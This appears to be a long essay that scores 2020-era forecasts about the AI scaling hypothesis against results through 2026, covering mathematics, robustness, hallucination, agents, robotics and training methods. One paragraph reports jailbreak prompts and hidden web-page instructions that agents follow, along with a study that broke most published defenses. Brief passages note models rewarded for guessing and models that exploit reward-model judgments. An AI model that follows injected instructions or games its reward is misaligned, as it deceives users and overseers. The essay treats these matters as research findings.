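In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman expected AI to do assembly-line work within ten years and to make new scientific discoveries only "in the decades after that". His predicted sequence still looked plausible at the end of 2025. AI had won olympiad gold, on problems whose answers people already knew, and had produced a few modest new results. In May 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969 requires.

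None of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open math problem with a million-dollar prize, in 2025. In 2024 the AI commentator Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of them would.

These results all came after the scoring date. In July 2026, several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence counted more than a dozen open research questions that AI agents had settled with formally checked proofs or counterexamples. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, in which AI agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours.

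On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge had guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as he put it in a quotation in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

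Altman's forecast of scientific discoveries therefore came true more than four years before the period he had named. McLau was wrong by less than a year. Branwen got the direction right in 2022, remarking that automated theorem proving "may be near a phase transition", but offered this only as a candidate for the surprise that seems to come every few years.

Proving a theorem is only part of a mathematician's work. Planned Obsolescence suggested in August that AI could now get a paper into a top journal, but several people replied that agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write one.

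### Learning from experience

GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt, and this ability strengthened with scale, as Branwen expected. Branwen's 2022 prediction concerned a model whose parameters keep changing as it works, so that it gets better at a job the way an employee does. No leading chatbot learned this way at the end of 2025. Some saved notes about a user and added them to later prompts, but conversations did not change the model's parameters.

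A small group of researchers thought the gap would close quickly. One forecaster in Taylor's collection wrongly predicted in 2025 that within six months a model would match GPT-4 while constantly updating itself, with effectively no limit on how much it could take in. Sutskever, quoted in the same collection, estimated in 2025 that AI that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

Results from 2026 show better learning within a single long task, the kind of learning GPT-3 showed, but over many hours. Planned Obsolescence treats video games as a test of this, because a player has to try things out and improve. In June, Anthropic's model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need. Agents did worse at the card game Slay the Spire 2, even with software built for the game. They won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none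 of 21 at a setting two levels higher.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one altered to make a model fail, such as a photograph of a cat with tiny changes that lead a classifier to label it a truck. In 2020 Branwen listed robustness among the benefits of training on more and harder tasks, but gave no threshold. The 2022 version was firmer and relied on a theorem from Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021).

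About n parameters are enough for a network to fit n noisy examples, each described by d numbers. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under fairly general assumptions, the network needs about n × d parameters for small changes in an input to cause only small changes in the output. For images, d is in the thousands, so a network can be large enough to classify every training image correctly but far too small to be robust to such changes.

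The theorem gives a size below which a network can't be robust, but a larger network may still learn a fragile solution. On the image test whose scores Steinhardt's forecasters had predicted, the best score rose only from 66.6% in 2022 to about 74% in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, fitted scaling laws to the test in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They concluded that scores would level off near 90% and that reaching that level by scale alone was impractical. People's scores also leveled off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer looked like the original objects.

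Chatbots had the same weakness in a more practical form. A carefully worded prompt could bypass a model's safety training, and a web page could contain hidden instructions that an agent reading it would follow. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses against such attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, so models still lacked robustness at the scoring date.

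### Invented facts

At the end of 2020 Sutskever said that OpenAI was aiming for models whose work nobody would have to check or correct. He set no deadline, so this can't be scored as a prediction, but OpenAI had not reached the goal by the end of 2025. He expected much of the improvement to come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they approve.

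Models invent facts partly because their developers reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a model with a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by declining to answer. OpenAI made this argument in September 2025, using the results of two of its small models on a set of short factual questions as an example. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest.

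The two models gave about the same number of correct answers, but the newer one gave about a third as many wrong ones. This improvement came from training the model on when not to answer. When it did answer, it was still wrong slightly more often than right.

### Dependable unsupervised work

A model that needs no checking could also work alone, for example by operating an ordinary computer. That ability arrived in 2020 if judged by demonstrations, but not until 2025 if judged by a benchmark. Almost as soon as OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in July 2020, people posted demonstrations of it controlling a web browser. Anyone who gives a demonstration can choose the task and leave out failed attempts, whereas scores on the OSWorld benchmark include failed attempts. OSWorld consists of 361 simple jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. The best system completed 24.5% of them in late 2024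 and 72.6% at the end of 2025.

Benchmarks are biased because their designers favor tasks that a program can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. A middling score can also combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A user could rely on it completely for the first group, but there is no easy way to tell in advance which tasks those are.

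Whether people pay for an AI system depends on how much harm its mistakes do and how easily somebody can catch them. A programmer can run the tests, discard a bad answer and ask again, so an assistant that fails one time in five is still worth paying for. This helps explain why revenue grew so fast while unsupervised work lagged. Epoch AI estimated the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, almost five times the figure a year before and nearly double what the survey's forecasters had expected. That growth is evidence against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that models were becoming useful only as fast as skeptics predicted, even as they became impressive as fast as optimists predicted. It doesn't show that customers had stopped checking the models' work.

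One forecaster claimed in 2025 that Manus, an agent that carries out tasks on the web, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months of further improvement. Nothing close to that happened. Marcus predicted the same year that no single system would manage more than 4 of the 10 difficult tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. Taylor grades Marcus's forecast correct and thinks that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks.

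The later evidence is similarly mixed. Planned Obsolescence found no clear case by August 2026 of an AI agent organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish, though agents seemed to have all the component skills. It described organizing a wedding for 100 guests as "very clearly far" off. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents independently completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

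In November METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

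Epoch AI ran the most direct test the same month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached the level of a hired contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, a serious flaw in systems meant to check their own work.

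A system that averages 82% would be a useful assistant, but someone would still need to review its work before it went out. If dependable unsupervised work means work that needs no such review, systems could not do it in 2025 and could do it only partly by November 2026.

### Household robots

Branwen argued in 2020 that poor learning from raw data was holding back robotics, and that developers could plug large models into other systems to give them an understanding of the world. The second claim has come true. A later appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes SayCan, a Google system from 2022. When someone asked for a can of Coke, a language model worked out the steps, and a robot found the can, picked it up and often brought it back. In 2025 Google built robot controllers on its Gemini models.

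By the end of 2025, robots had been shown fetching a can in a prepared kitchen, but general household robots were not yet in use. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid home robot due for delivery in 2026. For chores Neo had not learned, a 1X employee would steer it remotely with the customer's permission. Marcus predicted in 2025 that household robots would be "all demo and very little product" the following year.

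### Self-driving cars

Some proponents of the scaling hypothesis were pessimistic about self-driving cars. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, they still seem far off in 2023. In a 2022 follow-up, Branwen predicted no major progress on them, even if other robots came to work well, because cars could not run the largest models and had to be extremely safe. Branwen also thought the existing companies were too cautious and too attached to their old hardware, and suspected that a brash new startup might succeed instead.

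In May 2022, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, offered driverless rides to the public only in the suburbs of Phoenix. Two years later it was selling over 50,000 rides a week in several cities, and by April 2025 it was selling 250,000. At the end of that year, anyone could hail one of its driverless cars in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Branwen set no threshold for "major progress", but by any sensible one his prediction failed within its two-year window, and a cautious incumbent made the progress. Kokotajlo's wording is too vague to score, since a service can operate in a few cities while most people think of the technology as distant.

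Branwen was still right to be cautious about safety. Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, lost its California permit to carry passengers without a driver in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. Waymo reached the required safety by narrowing the problem. Its cars drive in areas that the company has mapped in detail, carry several kinds of sensor and can request advice from remote staff in unclear situations.

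Critics often said that only true reasoning could handle the endless rare situations on the road. Branwen replied in a 2020 essay that any model that handled them must have learned to reason. Waymo's cars get passengers to their destinations, but maps and remote staff handle some of the situations that were supposed to test whether the model could reason.

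## Whether scale alone produced the gains

Waymo added maps and remote staff to its neural networks, and language model developers made additions too, chiefly human feedback, reinforcement learning on tasks and long reasoning before each answer. The predicted results support the strong scaling hypothesis if models reached them because they were larger than GPT-3, but could well support the weak hypothesis if researchers had to change the method first. The most useful evidence comes from experiments in which a developer changed only the size or only the method.

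### The same network with different training

OpenAI ran such an experiment on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT without changing GPT-3's design. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a second network to predict their rankings and used its predictions as the reward in a round of reinforcement learning.

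Contractors who compared answers to requests from OpenAI's customers preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

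These figures measure preference, not ability. When a prompt asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, as if the request were the first item in a list. InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 could do many such tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully, and it still did better than InstructGPT on some public tests, including DROP. So the experiment shows that increasing size was an inefficient way to make a model useful, but not that the small model had learned as much as the large one.

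The Chinese company DeepSeek later ran an experiment that measured ability directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model the company made by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it any human-written solutions. The model writes 16 answers to each question. A program rewards each answer based on whether its final result matches the correct one or its code passes tests. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ignoring a second reward for correct formatting, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, they each score +1.73 and the wrong ones each score −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

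On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem 16 times and gave the most common answer. (The paper's first version gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats the older figure.) The number of parameters did not change, so a larger network can't explain the gain.

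More computation per answer explains part of the gain. During training, the model's answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Its score jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of reinforcement learning and inference compute.

The reinforcement learning also depended on pretraining. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, each one's score equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from them, so the method works only on a model that already gets some answers right. DeepSeek's researchers say that their base model could propose plausible solutions because its training data included a great deal of mathematics and code. The web pages in that data also included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The method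 was much less effective where no program could check the answer. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek needed human-written examples and kept the reinforcement learning short, because a model that trains for long against another model's judgments learns to exploit them.

### A larger pretraining run

In February 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model yet and presented as a test of scaling up pretraining. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). GPT-4o was OpenAI's standard chatbot model at the time, and o3-mini was a small reasoning model released a month earlier.

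| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, high setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
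| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so more pretraining still improved results. It also answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini and scored three times as high on the freelance jobs. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that reasons before answering, was well ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics and at fixing software. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning turned that base model into R1-Zero, which scored twice as high as GPT-4.5 on the AIME.

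This comparison isolates the effect of scale less well than the first two, because OpenAI also changed GPT-4.5's architecture, used data derived from smaller models, and gave it the usual post-training. Testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries. That is a smaller margin than InstructGPT's over GPT-3, though the two evaluations used different raters and prompts.

People disagreed about what GPT-4.5 showed. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, written by a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory Ai2, found improvements hard to see in ordinary use, apart from better factual knowledge. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called the model "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm", as quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*. Chen placed it at the next order of magnitude, counting efficiency gains as well as computing power.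 Epoch AI estimates that it used only about three times GPT-4's compute, so the rest of the tenfold gain would have had to come from better methods.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, its next major model after GPT-4.5, with less compute. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, this was because the company had focused on post-training a smaller model.

### How much better methods were worth

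Researchers often measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pretraining compute the old method would need to match it. In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated this gain for o1, which OpenAI had probably built from GPT-4o. It fitted an S-curve to the scores of earlier GPT models and extended the curve to find how much compute would match o1's score. On GPQA this was about nine times GPT-4o's compute, although the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20%. The central estimate for Anthropic's Claude models was similar, at about ten times, with a range of 1 to 100. About half of Claude's gain came from the training and half from longer thinking.

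The gain depended heavily on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed almost no improvement, and reasoning helped little with writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks also tend to test tasks with clear answers, where this kind of training works best, so the average gain on ordinary work may be smaller.

Another way to measure progress is to compare models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, uses this case to estimate that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year.

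Estimates of the general rate vary much more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, finds the least compute anyone has used to reach each level of ability and measures how fast that minimum falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei. Ho's own best guess is the only estimate in the table meant to cover all of post-training.

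Gains from methods multiply gains from compute, so the last column gives shares of the logarithm of the combined gain, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from better methods and data | Share of yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 41% |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 46% |
| Ho's best guess | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 59% (30% to 71%) |
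| MIRI | 60× | 72% |

Eli reached 55% by a similar calculation in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. MIRI's figure is the least relevant to the hypothesis because it describes developers who are catching up and can train on the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation. In one early case, distillation kept 97% of a model's ability using 3% of the compute.

Even the lowest of these estimates attributes a substantial share of the gains to methods and data, but one large study found that compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release period and developer. Because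 scores can't exceed 100%, they used log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. The study still found that methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year, in line with the lower estimates in the table.

That conclusion depends on how much compute the best models used. The study measures frontier progress from Meta's Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and it uses an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 60 times Epoch AI's estimate. With the higher estimate, compute adds 2.9 to the log-odds, more than the observed rise of 2.5. With Epoch AI's estimate, the same formula gives about 1.5, or 60% of the rise. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from that outside source, and compute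 was still the largest factor. The study left out reasoning models because it had no data on their inference compute. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale.

### What counts as a better method

The figures above combine different kinds of improvement. To separate them, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular innovations. Their experiments, together with some figures from other papers, accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data improved it by a factor of 3.7. Together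 these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

The strong hypothesis starts from a scalable architecture, and GPT-3 was already a transformer. Dividing the total gain of 3,360 by the transformer's share of 352 leaves less than a tenfold gain from everything else, including Chinchilla. The transformer's advantage also grows with scale, from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so some of what looked like a steady stream of inventions may have been the effect of using the transformer with more compute. These results favor the strong hypothesis, but they are fragile. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸, and they did not test better data or post-training.

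Ho thinks that data accounts for most of the progress that architecture can't explain. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two have fairly similar designs. The training text changed more. Developers now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and choose it to improve the abilities they want. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, so a benefit that appears only at larger scale can't explain that improvement.

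Better data doesn't fit either hypothesis well. It isn't the kind of new algorithm that the weak version requires, and it takes more than adding data, because people have to decide what the model should be good at and then find or create text that teaches it.

### Two readings of the 2020 texts

Whether these results count against the strong hypothesis depends on what its supporters were claiming. The strict reading is that a large enough next-word predictor would acquire every ability that matters. The broader reading is that simple, general methods would keep producing new abilities as compute grew, whether developers used it for pretraining, reinforcement learning or generating answers.

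The strict reading had supporters. The blogger who expected AGI by 2023 argued from next-word prediction alone, and still thought next-word prediction was enough after the date had passed. Parts of *The Scaling Hypothesis* also fit this reading, such as the remark that more powerful networks are "'just' scaled-up weak NNs" and the footnote that extrapolates GPT-3's loss to human level.

Most of the essay fits the broad reading better. Branwen treated the argument about next-word prediction as a separate claim, the "pretraining thesis", and had doubts about it. The essay's definition of the strong hypothesis refers to "all the tasks & data" and does not mention text. Many of its examples of what scale can do come from reinforcement learning, including programs that play Go and StarCraft. Branwen also asked whether GPT is part of AGI and answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part."

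The clearest passage describes OpenAI's bet in 2020, which according to Branwen was that simple reinforcement learning algorithms "like PPO", running on top of large, simple networks, could lead to powerful abilities. OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT two years later, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a simplified variant of it. So Branwen had already named the main components of both experiments, though not how to combine them.

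Branwen's question about a future agent also supports the broad reading, because the agent's huge transformer is only the "backbone" of a system that also plans and learns from rewards. The later note, "Roughly, yes", therefore makes sense only on that reading, though it responds to a question rather than a forecast.

Gains from inference compute have the weakest basis in the essay. Branwen complained that people were sampling from GPT-3 "in a dumb way" but did not predict how much a model would gain by writing thousands of tokens before it answered. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted in 2022 that "inner-monologue" techniques could improve further, but researchers had already shown that they worked. Kokotajlo came closer in 2021 by predicting models that write notes to themselves and work in "bureaucracies".

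The broad reading fits the texts, but it could be used to explain any success that took a lot of compute. To be worth testing, it has to rule something out, most naturally a system whose abilities developers must build one at a time. R1-Zero only partly passes that test. It used the same training rule for mathematics, programming and logic, but someone had to supply questions and a reliable checker for each subject. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. This resembles the piece-by-piece work that the weak hypothesis predicted, although the pieces are training tasks rather than modules of a brain.

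### Sutskever and his former colleagues

Ilya Sutskever, whom Branwen had named as one of the hypothesis's two main believers at OpenAI, later put less emphasis on scale. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the year after he left to start his own company, he said that research had again become the limit on progress, after several years in which scaling had set the direction. He did not think that a 100-fold increase in scale alone would transform AI, though he expected research to need large computers. This view is closer to the weak hypothesis than to either reading of the strong one.

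In its announcement of GPT-4.5, OpenAI described pretraining and reasoning as two complementary directions in which to scale, and said it expected larger pretrained models to be better foundations for reasoning. The results of 2025 are compatible with both positions, because research opened up reinforcement learning as a new direction, and developers then improved their models by putting more compute into it. The positions differ mainly on whether developers need another such discovery soon. Mertens and colleagues raise a different concern, that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute stops growing as fast as it has.

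### Verdicts on the two readings

The hypothesis itself had no date or threshold, so it can't be judged under the scoring rules. But we can judge whether the method in each reading of the hypothesis had produced the abilities of the best systems by the end of 2025.

The strict reading of the hypothesis, that scale alone would produce the gains, was partly right. Larger pretraining runs brought broad knowledge, fluent language and few-shot scores close to the curves fitted in 2020, and GPT-4.5 still improved on its predecessors. But the best results in mathematics, software and ARC-AGI came from models that had further training after pretraining and reasoned at length. A much larger pretrained model might have matched them. Nobody has published the experiment that would show whether it could, a comparison of the largest pretrained models before and after reinforcement learning, with the same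 limit on answer length.

On the broad reading, the hypothesis held for tasks with checkable answers and partly held overall. A few general training methods, applied to large transformers with growing amounts of compute, took AI from GPT-3 to olympiad gold in five years. These methods improved writing less, because no program can supply the reward for it, and by then they had not produced a model that keeps learning on the job. The broad reading also deserves less credit than a forecast would, because nobody in 2020 specified how much of the progress had to come from compute for the hypothesis to be right.
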